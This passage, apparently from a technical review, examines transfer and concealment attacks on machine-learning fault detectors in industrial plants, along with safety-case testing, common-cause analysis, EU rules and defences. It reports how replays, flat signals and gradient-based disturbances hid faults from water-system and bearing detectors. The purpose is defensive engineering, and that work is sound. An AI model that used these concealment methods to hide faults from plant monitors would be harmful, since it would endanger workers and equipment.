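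Reducing the attacker's data had little effect. With 5% of the normal recordings, the black-box attack still lowered recall to 0.22 on BATADAL. On WADI, 5% was about 16 hours of recordings, and the attack lowered recall to 0.24, which is lower than with the full set. The attacker also needs no labelled faults. But the recordings came from the target system, so these results don't cover an attacker who only has data from another plant.

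The black-box method isn't quite a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't first fool a source model and can change a reading by any amount. Erba and colleagues did test, though, whether the altered BATADAL readings also fooled other detectors. Before the attack, a recurrent detector had a recall of 0.63 and a convolutional one had a recall of 0.67. The altered readings lowered both. Recall fell more for the recurrent detector than for the autoencoder, and about as much for the convolutional detector as for the autoencoder. All three had learned from the same normal data and raised an alarm when their output differed too much from the actual readings.

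### Keeping up with the signal

An attacker on a running plant has to alter each set of readings before the detector receives it, and WADI produces a set every second. The white-box method took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would probably miss some deadlines. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds.

Erba and colleagues also ran both methods live on the testbed, with readings every 10 seconds. The detector caught four of five process manipulations without concealment, and none when either method concealed them. However, the attacker had access to every channel, and the researchers simulated the tampering with the sensor values. The trial shows that the calculation is fast enough to run live, but not that an intruder could get the necessary access.

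Timing an attack is harder with vibration signals. The attacks on bearing models calculate a disturbance from a complete window of 2,048 readings. On a live signal, the early readings would already have reached the monitoring system by the time the attacker had the complete window. The attacker would have to delay the signal or prepare a disturbance that works on many windows.

A prepared disturbance also has to line up with the machine's own vibration. If it contains a tone of frequency $f$ and arrives late by a time $t$, its first-order effect changes by a factor of

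$$\cos(2\pi f t)$$

A delay of 0.12 milliseconds, or about six readings at 48,000 a second, reverses the effect of a 4.2 kHz tone. For a 107 Hz tone, the delay needed is about 4.7 milliseconds. If the timing is random, the average effect is zero. Attacks that imitate another state's spectrum may tolerate timing errors better, because adding a frequency that the signal lacks raises that frequency's strength in the spectrum regardless of when the tone starts. This prediction comes from the calculation and needs testing on a real machine.

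### Readings that have to agree

Physical laws link many of a plant's readings. The level $h$ of a tank with cross-section $a$ depends on the flows in and out:

$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the tank's cross-section is 10 m², the level gauge covers 5 metres and the pump moves 0.05 m³ a second. If readings are scaled to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the attacker to change the level reading by 0.25 metres. FGSM might raise one reading by that much and lower the next by the same amount. If readings arrive every second, the level appears to fall by half a metre in one second, which would take 100 times the pump's flow. A mass-balance check would flag this even if a fault diagnosis model did not.

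Small, steady errors are harder to catch quickly. If the attacker reports the inflow 1% too low, the expected and reported levels differ by 0.05 millimetres after a second, but by 18 centimetres after an hour. Whether a check detects this error depends on the period over which it adds up the flows and how much sensor error it allows.

An attacker has even less freedom with other readings. A pump's on/off reading can't change by 0.1, and a stopped pump can't have a speed above zero. Erba and colleagues adjust their altered readings to follow both rules. Some vibration models take as inputs the peak acceleration, the average level and the crest factor, which is the ratio of the two, so an attacker who changes one of these has to change at least one of the others.

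Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, cite Erba and colleagues' work as evidence that such constraints make industrial attacks substantially different from ordinary adversarial examples. One might expect the constraints to reduce transfer too, but this isn't always so. If the balances are linear, the disturbance $\delta$ must satisfy $C\delta = 0$, where each row of $C$ is one balance. The attacker therefore uses only the part of the source's gradient that satisfies the balances, $Pg_s$, and the target's loss rises by about

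$$\varepsilon\,\lVert P g_t \rVert \cos\theta_P$$

Here $\theta_P$ is the angle between $Pg_s$ and $Pg_t$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the disturbance's overall size. The constraints can only weaken the best direct attack, since $\lVert Pg_t \rVert$ can't exceed $\lVert g_t \rVert$, but they may make the angle smaller or larger.

Suppose two models' gradients share a component of length 3 that satisfies the balances, and each gradient also has a component of length 4 that violates them, with these two violating components perpendicular to each other.

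| | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | $5\varepsilon$ | $1.8\varepsilon$ |
| With constraints | $3\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ |

The constraints weaken the direct attack but strengthen the transferred one, because they remove the part on which the models disagree. Real models could behave somewhat like this, because training does little to make them agree about physically impossible combinations, which never appear in the training data. If the models' shared component violated the balances instead, the constraints would stop the transfer completely. Physical constraints therefore won't necessarily reduce a transfer rate measured without them.

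### Signals that many detectors accept

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested whether detectors notice signals that violate the physics of a water system. They replaced the readings from anomalous periods with each sensor's long-run average, with random values of the same average and spread, or with earlier readings. The attacker needed neither the detector nor a model of the process. These are the recall figures for four published detectors when the attacker could replace every reading:

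| What the detector checks | No concealment | Average | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's recent pattern | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules linking sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One sensor's next value | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors, each at two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the four detectors mostly accepted readings that never change, which are implausible in a working water system. A flat signal contains no events, so the rules that describe events in the rule-based detector never apply.

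The fourth detector compares three sensors at two moments 100 time steps apart. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it to use only one moment, replacing the readings with each sensor's median lowered its recall from 0.99 to 0. When they retrained it to use only one sensor, all their attack methods worked. Its resistance therefore came from checking relationships between sensors and over time together. They describe it as resilient, but replaying all three sensors' readings defeated it completely. Replaying only two left its recall at 0.77.

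The results for the detectors in the second and third rows are less reliable. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild both from published descriptions, and neither caught even half of the anomalous time steps before any concealment. They also couldn't reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on the datasets its designers had used.

These attacks can work on several detectors without any gradient alignment. Suppose a detector looks only at a summary $m(x)$ of the signal, such as each sensor's average and range, and calculates its alarm score from that:

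$$D(x) = s\big(m(x)\big)$$

If a false signal $x'$ has the same summary as a normal signal $x_0$, then $D(x') = D(x_0)$ for any function $s$. Every detector that relies only on this summary will accept $x'$ if it accepts $x_0$. This holds even if the detectors' gradients are perpendicular. The attacker has to guess what the detectors ignore, while an attacker using FGSM has to guess which changes raise the target's loss. Attacks that copy another input's features through a shared backbone work for the same reason.

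The false signal may be very different from the true one, so it isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a person could also recognise such a signal as false. That would require someone to look at the readings.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, extended the comparison to six detectors. Earlier attacks designed for neural networks transferred "surprisingly well" to other kinds of detector, but against each detector, at least one generic method worked better. An attacker who knew what detectors commonly overlook would therefore have had little reason to build a source model.

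### Interfering with the machine

An attacker who can't write to the signal may still be able to reach the machine or its sensor. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues tested five physical interventions on a 7.5 kW fan motor at a fibre factory in Xanthi, Greece, during scheduled production stops. They gave the resulting data to four networks trained to recognise normal operation, a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller and a cracked support. These are the most common outputs of the network that had been the most accurate on ordinary faults:

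| Intervention | Most common output | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved slightly | Normal | 50.4% |
| Motor mounting bolt loosened | Cracked support | 66.9% |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Small weight added to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% |

The study did not test transfer. The researchers chose interventions that resembled faults in the factory's maintenance records, rather than using a source model to design them. All four networks nearly always classified the added weight as an unbalanced impeller, because the weight did unbalance it.

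Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count all these outputs as confusion, which overstates the networks' errors. "Unbalanced impeller" is a useful diagnosis when someone has attached a weight, and "normal" is correct for a healthy machine with a displaced sensor. The worn shaft is more worrying because it is a real defect that the network mostly missed. This could also happen without an attacker, after careless maintenance.

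A physical intervention affects every model that reads the sensor, but gives the attacker little control over the output. Transfer attacks require much more precision. To carry one out physically, the attacker would have to vibrate the machine so that the computed disturbance survived the mounting, the sensor and any filters. An experiment on one motor with five mechanical changes can't show whether this is possible.

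### Does an intruder need a transfer attack?

The case for taking transfer attacks seriously is that they need neither the target model's gradients nor any queries to it, so they suit a plant better than most other attacks on machine-learning models. An intruder can't compute a hidden model's gradients, and Erba and colleagues argue that querying a detector could raise the alarm. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, a study of image models, notes that query-based attacks often need thousands of queries for each adversarial example.

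The opposing argument is that an intruder has easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this to network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the features constrain one another. It describes simple changes made without any model as the most practical attacks.

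The water-system results support the case for simple tactics when the intruder controls every channel, since replays then did at least as well as the more elaborate attacks. The same should apply to a bearing monitor with one sensor, because there would be no other readings to conflict with a replay.

A more elaborate attack is useful mainly when the attacker controls only some channels, as with one controller on WADI, or can add to a signal but not replace it. It might also help an attacker who has no healthy recording of the machine, although that attacker would have trouble training a good source model.

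An intruder with access to stored records could also corrupt data the plant later uses for training. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests on a water treatment dataset, adding attack data labelled as normal did the most damage to detectors, while adding noise to normal data did comparatively little. Corrupting the training data requires no source model, but the attacker has to wait for the plant to retrain its detector.

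Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about gradients doesn't rule out transfer attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of using gradients. An attacker who did this on their own model and sent the result to the plant would still be using a transfer attack.

### Evidence from real incidents

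In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues report that they could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. This is limited evidence about plants, because if an altered signal made a fault diagnosis model output "normal", the plant might later record a missed fault and never look for an attacker.

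Reports of "real-world" attacks need careful reading too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and one of its categories is academics who tested real or realistic systems without malice. Such tests can show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out.

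Real attackers have falsified industrial readings. Erba and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent false sensor readings to hide the change. Stuxnet is much closer to their replay attacks than to a transfer attack.

### Results on deployed services

Tests on cloud image services provide some evidence of how well laboratory results hold up on deployed models. For *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on the major cloud platforms because, in their view, earlier research on transfer relied on simplistic controlled conditions.

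*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* argues that researchers have probably overestimated transfer by training the source and target models on the same data. The bearing experiments do this too. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar problem for attacks that query the target. Their published success rates exceeded 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but they were less effective on cloud services. Common mistakes in the earlier tests explain part of the difference.

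An attacker can send a cloud service any image in a standard format and usually see the output. An outsider can do neither with a plant, so laboratory transfer rates probably overstate the chance of a successful attack by an outsider even more for plants than for cloud services.

### Attacks planned by AI

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, to plan attacks on a liquid-mixing testbed with real industrial controllers. The software learned when to cause small disturbances that would wear out equipment and spoil the product without alerting a detector. The researchers tested it on five neural-network detectors:

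| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
| None | 17% to 28% |
| Partial | 29% to 69% |
| Full | Up to 99.95% |

Hiding the detector's details therefore provided considerable protection, though an attacker without them still gained something. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the water systems, because these attacks disturb the process itself, while the water-system attacks falsify readings to hide a disturbance.

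Pasikhani and colleagues assume that the attacker has already compromised a controller or its connections, so their results don't show whether AI makes breaking in easier. If it does, more intruders will be able to alter a plant's signals, but that would make replay attacks easier as well as transfer attacks.

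## How should an engineer measure transfer risk and put it into a safety case?

An engineer testing a plant's model has full access to the model and the plant's records, which most attackers lack. The engineer can build many possible source models and try attacks from each on recorded or simulated data, without touching the running plant. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It needs these tests to estimate the probability that the monitoring system misses a dangerous fault during an attack. Published transfer rates can't supply that probability because they range from almost zero to almost total between networks trained on the same recordings.

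### Choosing realistic source models

The test should start from a description of the attacker. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sort attackers by whether they can query the target, how much detail its answers contain, how closely their data match the target's, and how much data they have. The same questions lead to different source models for different people who might attack a plant:

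| Attacker | Data for the source model | Source models to build |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public recordings of similar machines | Several standard networks |
| Another customer of the same supplier | Recordings from their own machines | Networks adapted from the supplier's backbone |
| Contractor, or intruder with stored records | The plant's own recordings | Several networks, including the plant's own design |

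The first two attackers may have plenty of data that only partly resemble the plant's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic situation, but they found no published attack designed for it. A test that uses only the plant's own recordings would not cover it either.

For each attacker, the engineer should train several network designs from several random starting points, because the starting point alone can affect transfer. Four designs, three datasets and three starting points give 36 source models, which is manageable for networks the size of those used on bearings. At least one design should be deliberately smooth, since smooth source models produced the most transferable attacks on images.

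Neighbouring windows from one vibration recording are nearly identical. The engineer should therefore split the data by recording, or preferably by machine or date, and keep the test recordings out of the training data for every source and target model.

### Choosing attacks and a noise control

The attacks should include FGSM, PGD with several step counts, and an attack on several source models at once. For vibration signals, the engineer should add an attack that imitates a healthy bearing's spectrum. For process data, at least one attack should satisfy the plant's mass balances. The engineer should run each attack at several perturbation budgets, because transfer can rise steeply over a small range.

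The engineer should also test crude attacks. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring. The equivalents in a plant include replays, flat signals and constant offsets. Many of these exceed any small perturbation budget, so the engineer should report them separately.

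An engineer should test every altered signal on the target, including those that fail to fool the source. An attack can fool the target but not the source, as in the earlier example of two overheating alarms, and the usual transfer rate does not count such attacks.

The noise control should disturb the same signals as the attack, by the same amount. For FGSM, the engineer can randomly move each reading up or down by the full budget. This spreads the disturbance over all frequencies, so an attack concentrated on a few frequencies needs a second control with the same spectrum as the attack but random timing. If the second control does as much damage as the attack, the target is probably sensitive to those frequencies in general, and the attacker may not need a source model.

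Finally, the engineer should run the altered signals through the plant's complete alarm logic. Missing one 43-millisecond window doesn't matter if the alarm sounds on the next. Suppose an attack hides the fault in each window with probability 0.6, and the alarm needs only one detection in ten windows. If the misses were independent, the attack would hide the fault in all ten windows only 0.6% of the time. But an attack that works on one window will often work on the next, so the real rate can only be measured by testing on long recordings.

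### What to report

A report on these tests should give at least four miss rates for faulty signals. The figures below are invented to show how to read them:

| Faulty signals | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% |
| Random noise of equal size | 7% |
| Transferred attack, average over all sources and attacks | 19% |
| Transferred attack, worst source and attack | 52% |

Noise accounts for 3 of the 15 points that the average attack adds. The average represents an attacker who picks a source and method at random. A safety case should normally use the worst pair of source and method, because an attacker needs only one successful combination and may find it through skill or luck. The report should also give the false alarm rate on healthy signals, since a model that labels every signal faulty would never miss a fault.

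Each figure needs a measure of uncertainty. If 45 of 180 altered signals fool the target, the rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 32%. That calculation treats the signals as independent. If they came from six recordings with 30 windows each, and results within a recording had a correlation of 0.2, the 180 windows would carry about as much information as 26 independent ones:

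$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{180}{1 + (30-1)\times 0.2} \approx 26$$

The interval would then run from about 12% to 44%. Collecting more windows from the same six recordings would barely narrow it, so the engineer needs more recordings.

Picking the worst of many measured success rates also overstates the true rate. If 36 sources all had a true success rate of 20%, and the engineer tested each on 100 independent signals, the highest measured rate would typically be about 29%. The engineer can correct for this by finding the worst source-target pair on half of the recordings and measuring its success rate again on the other half.

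### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

A successful transfer shows that an attack is possible under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that one particular attack didn't work. If none of 100 independent signals fools the target, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%, but only for the source model, attack and budget tested.

Suya and colleagues show that an attack can fail because it was stopped too early. Researchers usually stop an attack after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, and one of the few studies of targeted attacks used 40. When Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, the success rate of one targeted attack rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. That run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. An engineer who had stopped the attack early would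 have reported that the model was fairly resistant.

The engineer should record the target's errors throughout the attack, because neither success on the source model nor the source's loss is a reliable guide to when to stop. In these experiments, the attacks fooled the source models almost every time after a few steps, while their success against the target was still low and rising. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked at about ten steps, although the source's loss kept changing in the attacker's favour. More steps also weakened some attacks between bearing models.

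This gives two useful figures, one at a stopping point chosen in advance and one at the step that did the most damage. An attacker with no feedback can't identify the most damaging step, but might reach it by luck. A safety case that relies on the lower figure, from the preset stopping point, should explain why the attacker won't see the model's outputs.

Attacks that fail to transfer can still succeed if the attacker sees the target's scores. Suya and colleagues had four source models and access to these scores. They first tried transferred attacks, then used queries to improve the ones that failed. Every attack eventually succeeded, after an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for the same query method without the source models. A plant that sends its diagnosis scores to a widely accessible dashboard should include this combined attack in its tests.

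An easy test can also hide differences between attacks. In the image experiments, nearly all the attacks succeeded against ordinary targets at a large budget, but some attacks' success rates fell below 60% when the researchers halved it. All of these figures come from image classifiers, so an engineer can't use them as estimates for vibration or process data. An engineer working with those data could make the same testing mistakes just as easily.

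Attacking the target directly at the same budget helps explain why a transferred attack failed. If strong direct attacks also fail, the target may be hard to fool. If a direct attack succeeds 90% of the time and transferred ones only 5%, the plant's security depends on the attacker not finding a better source model. The direct tests should include methods that don't use gradients, since one of these did better than gradient attacks against the radio-jamming detector in *CITADEL*.

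### How transfer undermines a vote

Plants often use redundancy so that one failure doesn't disable a safeguard. Suppose three models monitor a bearing, and an alarm sounds if at least two of them report a fault. If each model independently misses 5% of faults, together they miss only about 0.7%.

Now suppose an attack has made the first model miss the fault. Both of the others must detect it, so the vote fails if either one misses. If each misses with probability $p$, independently of the other, then

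$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

If each of the extra models ordinarily misses 5% of faults, the probability that they fail to detect the fault is 0.0975. If the attack transfers to each of them with probability 0.6, the probability of failure rises to 0.84, so they would detect the fault only 16% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a real fault is present, that the attack has certainly fooled the first model, and that all three models receive the altered signal. It also treats the vote as a single decision and assumes that the other two models miss independently of each other. That last assumption is doubtful, because an attack that fools the second model has probably exploited something common, which makes it more likely to fool the third as well. The effect of this depends on the voting rule:

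| Rule, after the first model has missed | Others each miss 5%, independently | Others each miss 60%, independently | Others each miss 60%, always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any one model detects the fault | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Alarm if at least two detect it | 0.0975 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Correlated misses make the system worse if any one model can raise the alarm, but better if two must agree, because correct detections also occur together. The engineer therefore can't calculate the vote's failure rate from the models' separate transfer rates. They should give each altered signal to all three models and count how often the vote fails.

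The first model's failure may also be uncertain. If an attacker builds the attack on a source model that isn't one of the plant's three, and each of those three misses independently with probability 0.6, the probability that at least two miss is 0.648.

If any one model could raise the alarm, faults would be harder to hide, but an attacker could cause a needless shutdown by fooling only one model. Making the three models differ more can also help, although training them separately may not be enough.

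### The common-cause beta factor

Safety engineers already have a method for failures that affect several components at once. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, requires them to include common-cause failures in reliability calculations. The beta-factor model does this by splitting a component's failure rate, $\lambda$, into two parts:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

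The first part covers independent failures and the second covers failures with a shared cause. If $\beta$ is 10%, one failure in ten affects the redundant components together.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes how the standard sets $\beta$. The engineer answers about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity, maintenance and training. The total score sets $\beta$ between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

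Experience suggests these values can be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and proposed values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. Even with field data, the estimate depends heavily on the formula. They counted 54 dangerous hidden failures among level transmitters, of which 41 were independent and 13 occurred in three common-cause events that affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a $\beta$ of 24%. A second formula, which counts each event as a double failure, gives 13%, and a third gives 18%.

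They explain common-cause failures by distinguishing a root cause, such as sand in a pipe, from a coupling factor, such as two similar valves in the same section of that pipe. In a transfer attack, the altered signal is the root cause, and shared training data, similar gradients and a common pretrained backbone are coupling factors. Listing what the models have in common is therefore a sensible first step for attacks as well as for accidental failures.

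The number $\beta$ itself is the wrong measure for an attack. A failure rate describes events that occur over time regardless of their consequences, but an attacker can wait for a fault, or cause one, and then choose a disturbance that affects every model. If the disturbance works, they can use it again. Ten years without an attack are also weak evidence about next year, because someone may publish a better method or gain a motive to attack the plant.

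Arithmetic gives another reason. Take two redundant sensors, each with one dangerous hidden failure per million hours, which technicians test once a year. The probability that a common-cause failure has disabled both when the plant needs them is about

$$\frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{0.1 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0004$$

where $\tau$ is the time between tests in hours. Raising $\beta$ to its maximum of 100% increases this only to about 0.004. If a transferred attack defeats the second safeguard with probability 0.6, no value of $\beta$ can represent it. The annual test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both models would respond correctly to an ordinary test signal.

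### Where an attack enters the fault tree

A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. An engineer can include transfer by estimating the probability that the monitoring fails given that an attack is under way. The tree for a bearing might look like this:

- The bearing fails without warning. This requires all three of the following:
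  - A dangerous fault develops.
  - The separate vibration trip, which stops the machine when vibration gets too high, fails to act.
  - The models' vote misses the fault, in either of these ways:
    - No attack is under way, and ordinary errors defeat the vote.
    - An attack is under way, and the altered signal defeats the vote.

The attack should appear as one event that affects all three models. If the engineer gives each model its own independent "attack" event, the software will multiply the events' probabilities and make the combined failure look very unlikely.

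Let $a$ be the probability that an attack is under way when a fault develops. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the vote misses the fault without an attack, and $q_A$ the probability with one. Then

$$P(\text{vote misses the fault}) = (1-a)\,q_0 + a\,q_A$$

With the three models above, $q_0$ is 0.00725. If the attack always fools the first model, $q_A$ is 0.84.

| Chance that an attack is under way during a fault | Chance that the vote misses the fault |
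|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A 1% chance of attack roughly doubles the number of missed faults. Tests on recorded data can estimate $q_A$ but not the chance of attack, $a$, which depends on who wants to harm the plant and what they can reach. Engineers also shouldn't calculate $a$ by dividing the expected number of attacks by the hours in a year, because a saboteur may cause a fault and hide it at the same time.

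Since nobody can estimate $a$ reliably, the engineer should also calculate the risk with $a = 1$ and check whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. If the vibration trip has its own sensor that the attacker can't reach, and it fails to act 1% of the time, both safeguards fail with probability 0.84 × 0.01, or 0.0084. If the trip reads the same altered signal as the models, the engineer can't multiply the two probabilities and should test the trip with the attacked signals too.

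Other methods of hiding a fault need their own branches. An intruder who replaces the whole signal with a replay doesn't depend on transfer, so a low $q_A$ for small disturbances doesn't make the plant safe from that intruder.

The safety case can then make a limited claim, such as "an intruder who alters this sensor's signal can't prevent the machine from stopping before the bearing breaks". This is easier to defend than a claim that the model is robust. The evidence would include the independent trip, the access controls and the transfer tests, with the attackers and budgets stated. The plant should repeat the tests after it retrains a model, changes a sensor or filter, or adopts a new backbone, and when researchers publish a substantially stronger attack.

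### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures should address where appropriate, but doesn't mention transfer. It also says redundancy, including backup plans, may provide robustness, but a second model that shares the first one's weaknesses would be a poor backup against an attack.

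These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), which came into force on 27 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems among the matters it covers. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

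Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and their safety components. The law firm adds that such a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, as well as because of its stated purpose. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that calling a diagnosis model a maintenance aid keeps it outside the rules. Many models that only schedule repairs may fall outside the high-risk category, so the engineer needs to establish what happens if the model is wrong.

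Machinery makers should check the final text before relying on the 2028 date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation. Tech Jacks Solutions reported, from what it described as a single source, that the provisional text from May 2026 made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI in machinery. As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems, where appropriate, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Altering a sensor signal could be such an attempt if a safety function depends on the signal.

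### Standards and government guidance

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, can help an engineer work out who could carry out an attack. It divides a plant into zones and the connections between them, and grades protection by the skill and resources of the attackers that the protection should stop. The engineer can use the same grades in a transfer test, so that the safety case and the security assessment are based on the same attacker.

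ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions and in the systems that protect against AI failures. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. An engineer can use it with IEC 61508 to record the model's limits, but still has to test the plant's own models to get the attack probabilities.

NIST's guide has a section on transfer, called "Transferability of Attacks". NIST also calls for testing defences against strong attacks that adapt to them, because researchers have broken many defences that had passed weaker tests. The guide is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable transfer rate.

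The most practical government advice for plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The voluntary guidance advises operators to include adversarial inputs in their threat models, but it doesn't cover transfer between models.

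Several of CISA's recommendations would still support a transfer test. CISA advises operators to test AI systems away from production first, and later on realistic equipment with hardware in the loop. The later tests could show whether a disturbance survives the plant's real filters and timing. CISA also recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs, which would give investigators records to examine after an unexplained missed fault. If an attacker could have altered the signal before it was logged, investigators would also need a record from a separate sensor.

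CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to a non-AI system, and training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. A threshold based on the model's confidence may not catch a transferred attack, because a model can be very confident in a wrong output. A technician who hears a bearing grinding while the screen shows "normal" has evidence that doesn't depend on the altered signal.

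## Which defences reduce transferred attacks, and what do they cost?

If transferred attacks work on a plant's model, an engineer can retrain the model, clean its inputs, add models with different weaknesses, or protect the signal before it reaches any model. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues compared several retraining and cleaning methods on data from the Tennessee Eastman process in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024).

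### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

The researchers used an extended version of the simulation, with 100 runs for each of 28 fault types. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a recurrent network (GRU) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), each taking 52 variables over 32 time steps as input. The networks have from about 150,000 to 3.5 million weights, but all three were 89% to 91% accurate on unaltered data.

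They scaled each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and tested perturbation budgets up to 0.3. Five of the six attacks were random noise, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for a small disturbance that just pushes the input across a decision boundary. For the sixth, they trained a separate MLP on the target's inputs and outputs, ran FGSM on it and fed the altered inputs to the target. An intruder on the plant's network might be able to record the inputs and outputs needed for training, but an outsider probably couldn't.

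This is the accuracy left in the unprotected TCN, which started at 0.90:

| Budget | Random noise | Transferred FGSM | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The transferred attack did almost as much damage as the white-box ones. The noise column provides a control, which the bearing studies lacked. At a budget of 0.03, noise reduced the TCN's accuracy by 7 points and the transferred attack reduced it by 38, which is strong evidence of transfer. From 0.06 upwards, noise alone caused most of the accuracy loss. Noise of 6% of a standard deviation removed a third of the network's accuracy, so the network would be a poor choice even for a plant that is never attacked.

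### What each defence does

The next table gives the TCN's accuracy with each defence. The accuracies on clean data for gradient regularisation and distillation are estimates based on the accuracy under the weakest noise.

| Defence | Clean data | Transferred FGSM, 0.03 | Transferred FGSM, 0.15 | White-box FGSM, 0.15 | White-box PGD, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
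| PGD adversarial training, many budgets | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Quantisation to 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gradient regularisation | About 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Defensive distillation | About 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FGSM training plus 256 levels | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

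In adversarial training, the developer uses an attack to alter training samples, then trains the network to label them correctly. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes, so the defence also works against attacks built on other models. After PGD training over many budgets, all three networks kept an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.77 against the transferred attack at every budget.

The defence raises the TCN's error rate on clean data from 10% to 23%. Training on FGSM samples with a single budget of 0.1 did not raise this error rate, but it also did not protect the TCN against attacks with budgets of 0.05 or 0.2.

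If a share $a$ of all signals carries a transferred attack with a budget of 0.03, the unprotected TCN's overall accuracy is roughly $0.90 - 0.38a$, while the adversarially trained TCN's accuracy stays at 0.77. The defence therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about a third of all signals. For the combined defence in the last row, the break-even point is about 5%. However, accuracy treats all errors alike, and an attacker will choose the moment when a missed fault does the most harm. An engineer should therefore repeat the calculation, weighting each kind of error by its consequences, and check which faults the retrained model recognises less well.

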